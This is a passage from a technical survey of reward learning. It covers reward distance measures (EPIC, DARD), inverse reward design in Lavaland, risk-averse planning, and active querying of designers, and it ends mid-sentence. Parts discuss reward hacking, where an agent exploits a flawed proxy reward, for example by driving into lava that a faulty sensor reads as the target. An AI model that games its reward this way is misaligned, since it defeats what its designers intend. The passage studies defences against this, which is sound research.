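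where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. The number K expresses how well the coverage distribution represents the behaviour that matters. At every time and for every possible step, K times the step's probability in the coverage distribution must be at least its probability under the policy that is optimal for the true reward, and also under the one that is optimal for the learned reward. If either policy takes a step that the coverage distribution leaves out, no finite K exists and the bound does not apply.

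Unlike a regret test, the bound applies to environments the researchers have never seen, provided that the coverage distribution includes the steps the two policies would take there. But the bound is very loose. In a grid with 49 cells and five actions, equal coverage of all conceivable steps allows K to be as large as 49 × 49 × 5, or about 12,000. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1 and a distance of 0.1, the limit on regret could be as high as 1.9 million, while the actual regret can never exceed 200. The theorem guarantees that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but it gives little information about regret at the distances that learned rewards have in practice.

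A large distance between two rewards does not guarantee high regret. If an environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, all policies have the same expected return, so even a policy trained on a completely wrong reward has zero regret. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no measure of distance between rewards can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise the bound for covering only optimal policies, which trained agents often fail to reach. They define worst-case regret over all pairs of policies, and EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. Their alternative distances give both, but only for one environment at a time. These distances treat two rewards as equivalent if both give each action the same average reward over its possible outcomes. In the earlier example of a jump onto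 a ledge, the learned reward would therefore count as equivalent to the true one in the training environment, and researchers would have to recalculate the distance for an agent with stickier shoes.

In PointMaze, the distances matched the training results well. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, all collected in the training maze. The last row is an artificial reward called Mirage.

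| Reward | Random policy | Expert | Mixture | Return in test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

The two rewards that trained good agents are within 0.1 of the true reward, while both AIRL rewards are at least 0.4 away. Calculating these distances doesn't require training agents, so the result supports the view that the problem was the AIRL rewards and not PPO. All three coverage distributions rank the four learned rewards in the same order. The regression reward is closer to the true reward than the comparison-based reward is, but agents trained on the comparison-based reward did slightly better in the test maze. The overall match between distance and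 performance is encouraging but not conclusive, because it rests on only four learned rewards and one changed wall.

### A reward designed to defeat the distance

Gleave and colleagues built the Mirage reward to show where EPIC fails. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. That state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall. A random policy rarely reaches it, and an expert has no reason to go there.

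Mirage is closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards when compared on the random policy's steps, and almost identical to it on the expert's. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the training maze and −29.1 in the test maze, about as badly as those trained on the state-action AIRL reward. The problem showed up only under the mixed coverage distribution, in which control switches between the expert and the random policy with a probability of 5% at each step. The expert gets the point around the wall, and the random policy then moves it away from the direct path to the goal.

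This does not contradict the regret bound. An agent that is optimal for Mirage goes to the mirage state and stays there, so the coverage condition requires data with many steps near that state. The expert's data would satisfy the condition only if K were enormous. But a researcher who has only the learned reward doesn't know where its optimal policy goes. The obvious way to find out is to train an agent on that reward, which EPIC was meant to make unnecessary.

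Training an agent exposed the fault in Mirage at once, even in the original maze, because an optimiser searches for high reward, while EPIC only checks steps sampled from the coverage distribution. But EPIC can detect a difference between two rewards even when no agent in the available environments would behave differently, as with Path and Cliff, which have a distance of 0.27. Using both tests therefore makes sense, as does adding the steps of agents trained on the learned reward to the coverage distribution.

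Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. In one experiment, Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a tiny square away from the goal. On the steps collected there, the regression reward had a distance of 0.71 and the state-action AIRL reward had 0.56, even though agents trained on the regression reward performed far better.

Like test regret, EPIC requires researchers to know the true reward. When they don't, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned from different data or by different methods, because they consider rewards that agree more likely to be right. This check would miss mistakes the methods share, just as averaging an ensemble doesn't remove errors its members share.

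### Steps that cannot happen

EPIC's adjustment for shaping pairs states at random, so it uses rewards for steps that no agent could take. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Training doesn't include such steps, so a learned reward's output for them may be arbitrary, and this affects the EPIC distance.

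To isolate the problem, they wrote a reward that is equivalent to the true one for every possible step and returns random noise for impossible steps. An agent never encounters the noise, and agents trained on this reward did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. Yet in a game where the agent must reach goals and avoid bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.64 when the coverage distribution came from a random policy.

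Wulfe and colleagues' alternative is the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It uses a model of the environment to predict where actions lead. The adjusted reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is now a state that action A could lead to from s, and S″ a state that it could lead to from s′. The last term can still pair states that no single action connects, but they are close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

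DARD gave a distance of 0 to the equivalent reward with the noise. It also did better than EPIC on learned rewards for a simulated robot arm, where agents trained on a regression reward had a return of 82 and those trained on a comparison-based reward had a return of 33. With coverage from a random policy, EPIC wrongly put the comparison-based reward slightly closer to the true one (0.165, against 0.182 for the regression reward). DARD correctly put the regression reward closer (0.050 against 0.064). Replacing the simulator with a learned model of the dynamics made little difference to this ranking.

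However, DARD assumes the dynamics will stay much the same. EPIC includes impossible steps in its comparison because they may become possible in a new environment. DARD cannot detect when two rewards differ only on steps that are currently impossible. That limitation is reasonable for a robot arm that will always obey the same physics, but much less so for a test of what happens when a wall is removed.

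The objection to impossible steps, such as teleports, also matters less in PointMaze. Wulfe and colleagues note that the maze's true reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state, so networks that learn it tend to ignore the next state and give sensible values even for teleports. A state-only reward cannot depend on the next state, so teleports do not explain the large distance of the state-only AIRL reward.

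DARD itself does badly in this maze. Wulfe and colleagues fitted a regression reward directly to the true reward values and measured its distance from the true reward. EPIC gave 0.015 with random coverage and 0.034 with expert coverage, while DARD gave 0.195 and 0.480. Agents trained on the regression reward scored −8.0, compared with −4.7 for the true reward, so it was imperfect but far from useless. Yet DARD's 0.480 would make it seem hardly better than the state-only AIRL reward did under EPIC.

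The cause is that each step is short. The true reward changes smoothly across the floor, so all the steps available from one place have almost the same reward. Suppose they differ by at most 0.01 and the network's error is typically 0.02. DARD compares each step with its neighbours, so mostly error remains after the adjustment. EPIC compares steps from all over the maze, where rewards might differ by 1, so the same error hardly matters. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, the DARD distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048, much closer to EPIC's 0.006 and 0.025. They therefore advise using DARD only where at least some neighbouring steps have clearly different rewards.

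## Lavaland: treating a written reward as evidence

Each reward in the PointMaze tests was a single function, with no indication of where it was unreliable. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) infer a posterior over true rewards from a reward function that an engineer has written by hand. They treat this function as a proxy reward, whereas an agent would normally take it literally. They assume that the engineer chose it because it led to good behaviour in the training environment, and that it may be wrong about anything that environment did not contain.

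In their example, Alice is building a robot that has to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for getting to the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. After deployment, the robot comes to a field of lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the reward for crossing it is whatever her program happens to output, and the robot may drive straight in.

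Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their approach to how people interpret each other in conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all." Alice's silence about lava doesn't similarly imply that she is indifferent to it. A penalty for lava would have made no difference in her training environment, so she had no reason to write one even if she wanted the robot to avoid lava.

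### The likelihood and the posterior

The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she likes in training:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the proxy's behaviour in training)

A higher β means that Alice is better at designing rewards. The model of human choices is the same as at the start of the report, except that the options are now all the reward functions Alice could have written.

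Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, and every step adds −1 to a route's value. One route takes four steps, two of them on grass, and the other takes six steps on dirt. With Alice's reward, the robot takes the dirt route. Assume that half of the rewards she could have written lead to the dirt route and that β = 1. If the true value of a grass cell is −0.5, the grass route is worth −5 and the dirt route −6, so the chance that Alice writes a reward leading to the dirt route is 0.27. If the true value is −2, the grass route is worth −8 and the chance is 0.88. If the two values have equal prior probabilities, the posterior probability of −2 is therefore 0.77.

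In general, let w be a candidate true reward and G(w) the return that the proxy's behaviour earns under w in training. Then

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × G(w)) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × return under w) over the behaviours of all the proxies Alice could have written. Without it, the method would favour any candidate that gives a high reward to everything. But calculating Z(w) takes a lot of computation, because finding the behaviour for each proxy means solving a planning problem. Four terrain types with ten possible weights each give 10,000 proxies, and 50 features would give 10⁵⁰.

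Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first estimates Z(w) from a random sample of proxies. The second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories. This has the same effect as pretending that Alice demonstrated the proxy's behaviour β times and inferring a reward from those demonstrations.

The second approximation makes the drawback of the approach clear, because it keeps the behaviour but discards the numbers Alice wrote. Even if she meant exactly −2 for grass, −20 will still be plausible under the posterior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use more of what the designer wrote. Their method is meant to change a written reward only on steps where comparisons show that it is too high. This would be a problem for lava, because terrain that appears in no comparison would probably keep its written value.

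### Lava and the worst case

Lava is absent in training, so its value remains as uncertain as it was under the prior, provided that the prior treats lava separately from other terrain. An agent that plans with the average reward ignores this uncertainty. Suppose the posterior gives equal probabilities to lava values of −10, 0 and +10. The direct route to the target takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, while the detour takes eight steps. The direct route has an average return of −4 and the detour has a return of −8, so the agent crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used a risk-averse planner. It draws a sample of rewards from the posterior and chooses the trajectory with the best return in the worst case:

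best trajectory = the one that maximises (the lowest return under any sampled reward)

The direct route earns −14 in the worst case, so this planner takes the detour. The table shows each planner's regret for the three possible values of the red cell.

| True value of the red cell | Return of direct route | Return of detour | Regret when planning with the average | Regret when planning for the worst case |
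|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 | 0 | 4 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 | 0 | 14 |

If the posterior is right, the cautious planner has a mean regret of 6, compared with 2 for the other planner. Its worst-case regret is also higher, because it could miss something valuable. But it raises the lowest possible return from −14 to −8, which justifies the extra regret if a return of −14 means the robot is destroyed.

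The prior can also make the agent careful. If the possible values were −100, 0 and +10, the average would be −30. Even an agent planning with the average would then avoid the red cell. A designer who believes unfamiliar terrain is more likely to be disastrous than wonderful could therefore put that belief into the prior.

The result of worst-case planning also depends on where each candidate reward has its zero. Suppose we measure every return relative to the direct route's return under the same candidate reward. The direct route then always scores 0, while the detour scores 6, −4 or −14. The worst case is now the −14, where the detour misses the +10 for lava, so the planner crosses the lava. Planning with the average doesn't have this problem, because the change shifts both routes' averages by the same amount.

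Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three zero points. The one that worked best was the average mix of features that the proxy's behaviour produced in training, which makes the agent fall back on what is familiar. They think it did so because the test maps were similar to the training maps. The robot therefore avoided lava partly because the posterior was uncertain and partly because this planner preferred familiar terrain.

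### Four versions of Lavaland

Lavaland is a grid in which the robot can move in four directions. Apart from the target, the training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared the risk-averse agent with one that took the proxy literally by counting how often each entered lava in four conditions.

- **Missing terrain:** The agent has a separate feature for each terrain type, including lava, but lava is absent in training.
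- **Disagreeing sensors:** Two sensors both identify the terrain correctly in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- **Raw observations:** The agent sees 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain, and has no lava feature. The researchers fitted the proxy to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, with values of −0.2, 0.1 and 1.
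- **Classified observations:** A classifier labels each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the proxy uses these labels.

The sensor condition models reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. In training, a target always triggers both sensors, so behaviour depends only on the sum of the two target weights, and a reward that relies on one sensor is as likely as one that relies on the other. An agent that takes the proxy literally may rely on the sensor that misreads lava as the target and drive into the lava. The risk-averse agent considers both possibilities and heads for a cell that both sensors identify as the target.

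In the first two conditions, the risk-averse agent entered lava less often than the literal one. The results with raw observations were similar, even though nobody had told the agent that lava was a category. Lava produced combinations of numbers that had not occurred in training, so the posterior was uncertain about them.

Both agents did worse with the classifier. It has no label for lava, so there is a fair chance that it will label at least one lava cell as a target. The inference uses these labels, which discard most of the information that the cell looked unusual, and the posterior can't express uncertainty about differences that the labels don't preserve.

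The experiments also made caution look better than it generally would. Lava was the only new terrain, and the researchers counted only how often the robot entered it, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The reward designers were also simulated, and one reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) for NIPS, a machine learning conference, asked to see the method tested on a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a person. Another reviewer asked how to choose the prior, which matters a lot when the posterior for a new feature is the same as the prior.

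### Harmless novelties

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that a robot could refuse to cross new red flooring because it might be lava. They suggest that a self-driving car should slow down for an unfamiliar object on the road, but a vacuum cleaner needs less caution around an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.

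Their method, BROIL, lets the user decide how cautious to be. It maximises

λ × average return + (1 − λ) × average return in the worst cases

where the worst cases might be the worst 5% of rewards in the posterior. With λ = 1 the agent ignores risk, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. In the red-cell example, if the worst third of cases counts, the agent crosses when λ is above 0.6. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (2021)* extends BROIL to tasks with continuous states and actions.

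Here too, the agent's behavior depends on the zero point as well as on λ. In one experiment, a single demonstration in a grid of red and white cells suggested that the demonstrator preferred white. With λ = 0, the agent still took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also have negative reward and the longer route crossed more of them. When Brown and colleagues measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red completely.

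Other methods try to find out what the unfamiliar thing is. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks a mentor when its state is unlike those it has already asked about. *GIFT* (2026) infers the person's broader intent, matches each new state to the training state most similar in terms of that intent, and reuses the reward learned there. This could let a robot treat red carpet like any other floor. But if the method matched lava to red carpet, the robot would treat the lava as safe and drive into it, while a cautious planner would avoid it.

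Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) also plan for the worst case in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy on the steps taken by a reference policy, and train an agent for the worst reward that fits this assumption. In five simulated environments, their agents had higher worst-case returns than agents trained with an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy.

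They also proved a lower limit on how much the new policy improves on the reference policy:

improvement ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

G is the gain in proxy reward, and D measures how far the new policy's steps depart from the reference policy's. Both rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's steps. With r = 0.8, G = 1 and D = 2, the improvement is at least 0.2. If D rises to 5 with the same G, the lower bound drops to −0.4, so the new policy might be worse than the reference policy. If the agent takes a step that the reference policy never takes, D is infinite and there is no guarantee. So if the reference policy never crossed the red carpet, the agent must avoid it to keep the guarantee. The bound also applies only if the true reward has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

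### Separate rewards for separate environments

Training in more environments reduces the need for caution, because fewer things are new at test time. But it makes the designer's job harder, since a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let people write a different reward for each environment. They treat each one as evidence about the same true reward and multiply the likelihoods:

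P(w | proxies 1 to N) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) × … × P(proxy N | w, environment N)

Suppose one map has grass but no gravel, and another has gravel but no grass. A designer sets grass to −3 and gravel to 0 for the first map, then gravel to −5 and grass to 0 for the second. Each zero is for a terrain absent from that map, so it doesn't affect the likelihood. The posterior for grass is therefore based on the first map, and the posterior for gravel on the second. Averaging the two rewards would instead halve both penalties.

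Ratner and colleagues ran two user studies comparing designing a separate reward for each environment with designing a single reward for all of them. In one, 30 participants used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid maps, and the researchers measured regret on 100 other maps. In the other, 60 participants set weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move near a person, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average, and regret in the test environments was 69.8% lower. Participants also rated the separate approach 84.6% higher for ease of use.

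Some of this improvement could have come from the inference rather than the separate design, so the researchers also treated the single reward as evidence and planned with the average of the resulting posterior. In the grid study, this gave lower regret than using the reward literally, but separate design still did better. Inverse reward design can therefore help with rewards written by real people, even without a risk-averse planner. However, the participants had an easier task than Alice because the researchers showed them the route the robot should take.

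Follow-up studies with grid maps found smaller but still substantial benefits, with 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret on average. Designing a reward for each map separately helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each map was about as hard as the whole problem. Regret was also lower when only a narrow range of rewards produced the desired route. Such maps are harder to design for, but a reward that works on them is stronger evidence about what the person wants.

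The most useful environments can look easy. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, where a program chooses which environment the designer sees next, a nearly empty road with two other cars revealed a reward that made the simulated car crash.

### Keeping the true reward in the posterior

As with the cake-baking robot, a reward that matches the true one only in training may fail elsewhere. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that a posterior meant for a new environment needs to contain the true reward itself. It can't if the true reward is not among the candidates, which in Lavaland are weighted sums of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum would represent the true reward well. More evidence would then concentrate the posterior on a wrong reward.

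A similar problem arises when two sources of evidence conflict. A person may say they want avocado toast but nearly always choose cake. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that both models of the person are right. If one is wrong, every candidate reward may fit one of the sources badly, and the posterior can favour a reward that makes little sense. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore looked for ways to combine two rewards while allowing that either could be wrong.

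The test kitchen contains flour, which the agent can turn into pasta or dough. Dough can then become cake or toast. One reward gives 3 for cake, 1 for pasta and 0 for toast, and the other swaps the values of cake and toast. The agent avoids actions that would prevent it from doing well under a reward it still considers possible.

Their main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, keeps rewards that produce a mixture of the two original rewards' behaviours in the training environment. Both original rewards lead to dough, so the agent should make dough and leave the choice between cake and toast open. A broader version also considers rewards that take some weights from one original reward and some from the other. These include a reward of 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta, so the agent should leave the flour unused.

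With the narrower posterior, the agent can proceed to cook, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that none of this posterior's rewards leads to a lower true return in the training environment than the worse of the two original rewards. But if the person wants pasta, both original rewards overvalue something else, and only the broader posterior contains the true reward.

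## Flight shopping and Chilly World: choosing between reward functions

In Lavaland, the designer gave the robot a single reward function, which left some uncertainty about the intended reward. Mindermann and colleagues developed active inverse reward design, which queries the designer to reduce this uncertainty. A program offers the designer a small set of reward functions, and the designer picks the one under which the agent behaves best in the training environment. The program updates its posterior using the same likelihood as in Lavaland, then uses the posterior to choose the next set.

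Their example is a robot that buys healthy food. Its designer rewards vitamin A but forgets to penalise maltodextrin, an unhealthy ingredient, because nothing in the first shop contains both. In another shop, the robot buys an energy bar that contains both. An agent that books flights could fail in the same way. Suppose the user's true reward is −1 for each dollar of the price, −5 for each stop and −3 for an overnight leg. The designer writes a reward that has the first two weights right but leaves out overnight legs. The omission does no harm as long as the best flight on offer is a daytime one. Now suppose the agent must choose between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop. The written reward gives them −6 and −8, so the agent books the overnight flight. Their true values are −9 and −8, so the regret is 1.

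### Why bad options are worth comparing

A designer who only ever reports the best behaviour may never reveal the missing weight. Suppose the training environment offers three flights:

| Flight | Value if an overnight leg costs 3 | Value if an overnight leg costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A: $5, nonstop, daytime | −5 | −5 |
| B: $3, one stop, daytime | −8 | −8 |
| C: $6, nonstop, overnight | −9 | −6 |

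Flight A is best in both columns, so a perfectly reliable designer would pick a reward that leads to A whichever column is true. Asking again would not show which one is. The columns differ in how they rank B and C, but that ranking doesn't affect which flight to book while A is available.

To learn whether the designer minds overnight legs, the program can offer the designer a choice between two reward functions that are both wrong. One has weights of −1 for price, −1 for a stop and 0 for an overnight leg, which makes the agent book B. The other has weights of −1, −5 and +3, which makes it book C. A designer who dislikes overnight legs will tend to pick the first.

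With β = 0.5, the value Mindermann and colleagues used, the designer picks the first reward with probability 0.62 if an overnight leg carries a 3-point penalty and 0.27 if it carries none. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, this choice raises the probability of the 3-point penalty to 0.70. If the designer had instead chosen from three rewards, one for each flight, and picked the one that leads to A, the probability would have risen only to 0.57.

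That difference changes what the agent books, because the agent plans with the average reward under the posterior. After the comparison of two bad flights, it uses a penalty of 2.1, so the $6 overnight flight is worth −8.1 and the agent correctly books the daytime flight, which is worth −8. After learning the designer's favourite, it uses a penalty of 1.7, so the overnight flight is worth −7.7 and the agent still wrongly books it.

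### Choosing the question

The program looks for the question whose answer it expects to reveal most about the true reward. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits for something certain and 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The score of a question is its expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w) over the candidate rewards w

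The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second is how much of this uncertainty would remain even if the program knew the true reward, because the designer sometimes makes mistakes or has no preference.

In the flight example, the program is almost completely unsure whether the designer will pick the reward that leads to B or the one that leads to C, so the first term is 0.99 bits. The second is 0.90 bits because this designer is rather unreliable, which leaves a gain of 0.09 bits. Offering the rewards for all three flights has a gain of only 0.06 bits. If the program instead offers two rewards that both lead to A, the designer is equally likely to pick either, so both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. A program that always asked the question whose answer it found least predictable would choose this one and learn nothing from it.

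A pool of 100 reward functions contains about 75 million sets of five, so finding the best set by checking them all takes a lot of computation. The program instead builds the set greedily, adding one reward function at a time and choosing whichever raises the gain most, which takes about 500 evaluations.

Planning also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to compute how the agent would behave under each reward it might offer. It does this once for each reward in the pool, before the first question, and stores the results. The posterior can still cover a million candidate rewards without planning for each one, because updating it only requires the value of each stored behaviour under each candidate. Inference from a single written reward also requires planning for many rewards, but uses those plans only to calculate the likelihood of one choice. Choosing the best reward from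 a pool of 100 has 100 possible outcomes, while small questions can gradually uncover a complete ranking of the pool, which has about 10¹⁵⁸.

### Setting a few weights

Because a person can compare five behaviours but not five hundred, Mindermann and colleagues also tried feature queries, in which the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the remaining one or two. They imagine an interface where the designer moves a slider for each free weight and sees how the agent's behaviour changes. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* used similar sliders, but its participants had to set all the weights.

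The fixed weights don't need to be right. Suppose the program fixes price and stops at their true weights, −1 and −5, and asks for the weight on overnight legs. The agent books A if the slider is set below +1 and C if it is set above, so setting the slider amounts to choosing between A and C. If the program instead fixes stops at −1, which is wrong, the agent books B below +2 and C above, and the choice between B and C is more useful. As in Lavaland, the program learns from the resulting behaviour, not from the number itself.

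Choosing a feature query means choosing which weights to free and what values to give the rest. The program adds free weights greedily. It sets the fixed weights by finding a good starting point with a small random search, then improving it by gradient descent, usually in about ten steps. A version that needs less computation leaves the fixed weights at zero.

### Regret in 100 new environments

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in two kinds of environment. In the shopping task, the agent picks one of 100 products, each described by 20 random features. In Chilly World, the agent walks around a 10-by-10 grid with random walls and 20 objects, and it should stay close to the hot objects and away from the cold ones. The 20 features are the agent's distances to the objects.

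A simulated designer answered 20 questions about a single training environment. The researchers then measured the regret of an agent that planned with the posterior mean in 100 random test environments, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Most experiments had a million candidate rewards. Identifying one of them requires about 20 bits of information, and the answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, so 20 such answers would be barely enough even if each carried a full bit. A choice from five options can carry up to 2.3 bits.

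The first experiment used random questions and only 10,000 candidate rewards, so that the researchers could compare small questions with the largest possible one. Each question offered 2, 10, 50 or all 10,000 rewards. Offering all 10,000 is ordinary inverse reward design, repeated 20 times. Larger questions were more informative at first, but those with more than 10 options led to worse results in the end, and offering everything was worst. With small questions, the entropy of the posterior fell almost to zero, so the program had practically identified the true reward. With ordinary inverse reward design, the program remained uncertain. A large set keeps eliciting the best behaviour even after the program has identified it, while a small random set probably leaves that behaviour out.

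With a million candidates and five options per question, greedily chosen questions led to lower regret than random ones, and both did better than ordinary inverse reward design. Greedy selection did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random sets. Its advantage over random questions grew as the program learned more, probably because random questions seldom address the little that is still uncertain.

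When the program chose which rewards to compare, larger sets worked better. Total test regret over the whole series of questions fell as the sets grew from 2 rewards to 3, 5 and 10. This is consistent with the first experiment, because the program could now pick ten rewards that were all worth comparing.

Feature queries took less effort for the designer to answer. In Chilly World, asking the designer to set one weight at a time worked about as well as asking them to choose from ten complete reward functions. Choosing which weight to ask about helped, and optimising the weights that were held fixed could help considerably more.

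### Linear questions about a quadratic reward

All of this assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, but real preferences may not be. A traveller might not mind a stop or an overnight leg but hate a stop in the middle of the night. If the penalty is 1 for a stop, 1 for an overnight leg and 10 for the two together, no weighted sum can express this, because it would have to give the combination a penalty of 2.

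A quadratic reward can represent interactions between features because it also has weights for their products. Mindermann and colleagues tested a case where the true reward was quadratic but the questions offered only linear rewards, which are easier for people to interpret. The program could still infer the quadratic reward. The rewards it offers only have to produce behaviours worth comparing, and it can then compute the posterior by evaluating those behaviours under candidate rewards of any form. Similarly, a traveller can say which of two flights is better without knowing anything about quadratic functions.

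When the inference assumed that the true reward was linear, the posterior ended with low entropy but regret was high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected this failure when the true reward is not among the candidates. Entropy is therefore a poor guide to success. A researcher who saw only the posterior would conclude that the questions had worked, and a risk-averse planner would act with little caution.

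### Rewards or trajectories

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare trajectories, which a program could also choose for their information gain. Mindermann and colleagues argue that it is better to choose among reward functions because there are fewer to search. Twenty weights describe any linear reward, whereas a walk of 20 steps with four possible moves at each step can follow about a trillion paths. Searching the smaller space produces better-targeted questions, which in their tests were enough to recover the true reward and therefore to do well in new environments. They knew of no other method that had demonstrated this.

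They also acknowledge that a preference between reward functions is a preference between the trajectories these lead to. The likelihood depends only on those trajectories. If two rewards lead to flights B and C, choosing between the rewards changes the posterior exactly as much as comparing B and C directly would under the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. Any advantage of reward queries must therefore come from which behaviours they show the designer.

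Asking about reward functions also limits which behaviour a question can show, because an agent that plans perfectly only shows behaviour that is optimal for one of the rewards on offer. If three otherwise identical flights cost $4, $5 and $6, no linear reward makes the $5 flight the single best choice, so a question about linear rewards won't single it out. A question about trajectories could single out the $5 flight, which might be the one needed to find out whether an overnight leg is worth another dollar.

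Reward queries also require an agent that can optimize each reward. This is easy in flight shopping or a small grid. But a simulated robot needed about 70 hours of practice to learn a backflip from human feedback, and at that rate, a pool of 100 rewards would take 7,000 hours before the designer saw the first question. Mindermann and colleagues suggest computing the policies in advance, which saves the designer time but doesn't reduce the computation. Comparisons of clips, by contrast, use whatever the agent is already doing.

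One practical advantage of a reward function over a clip is that the designer can run the same function in many environments and judge the results in each.

### What the simulated designer leaves out

The designer in these experiments was a program that drew its answers from the same formula the inference used, with β = 0.5 in both. The inference therefore had a perfect model of the designer, including how often the designer made mistakes. The low regret shows that the questions were informative if people answer this way, but the experiments didn't test whether they do.

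People's mistakes may be systematic, in which case their effects can accumulate over many questions, whereas random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose a designer compares flights B and C but doesn't notice that C leaves at night. The flights then appear to be worth −8 and −6, so the designer will usually pick the reward that leads to C. The program takes each such answer as evidence that overnight legs are harmless. Three such answers would lower the probability of the 3-point penalty from 0.5 to 0.12.

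The test environments came from the same generator as the training environment, so only their options or layout were new. They had the same 20 features with the same range of values. This is a fair test of whether the agent had learned the right trade-offs, which the flight-booking agent failed to do. But the test environments had no new feature like lava, and no question about a training environment without lava could have helped the agent handle it.

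The researchers also gave the program the features. In the shopping robot example, the features already included a food's maltodextrin content, and the designer had only forgotten to give it a weight. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that the method could be used with learned features, and that repeating the questions could improve those features, but they didn't test this.

The experiments also did not include a method that compares trajectories. The baselines were random reward queries and ordinary inverse reward design, so the results show that it helps to choose the questions rather than ask them at random, and to keep them small. They don't show whether the same number of well-chosen trajectory comparisons would have led to higher or lower regret.

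### The same question in several environments

In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Panagiotis Liampas uses the fact that a reward function can be run in any environment. The program collects environments in batches and chooses the set of five rewards with the highest information gain over the whole batch. The designer then answers the question separately in each environment, and the program updates the posterior after every answer. It carries this posterior over to the next batch.

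Liampas compared this with asking everything in one environment, using 12-by-12 grids and the original method's code. With a single environment, regret was close to zero after about 50 answers, but the posterior never settled on the true reward. The batches identified it exactly:

| Batches | Environments in each | Questions for each batch | Answers before the reward was exact |
|---|---|---|---|
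| 4 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

In the last row, the designer answered one question in each of ten different grids. The number of answers fell as the environments became more varied, which makes sense because two rewards may lead to the same route in one grid and different routes in another. The single-environment method might have done better with the more thorough ways of choosing questions that Mindermann and colleagues tried, which Liampas found too computationally demanding to run. Those methods would speed up learning, but they couldn't separate rewards that lead to the same behaviour throughout the only grid available.

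The designer has to judge each environment separately. When Liampas tried asking for one overall answer per batch, the posterior did not converge on any reward. A reward can be the best of the five in one grid and the worst in another, so an overall answer is ambiguous. These tests used random batches, whereas the program in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* picks each new environment for its information gain.

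Batches also let the designer answer questions about things that were missing earlier. In another test, each of six batches introduced new features, which had been zero in all earlier batches. Regret reached zero after about 40 answers, only slightly more than when all the features were present from the start. This test comes closer to the lava problem than anything in the original experiments, although the program already had a slot for each new feature and needed answers from environments that contained it.

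An agent in use may meet the new feature before anyone has answered a question about it. Liampas therefore added a cautious planner, which scores each cell by

average reward − c × variance of the reward

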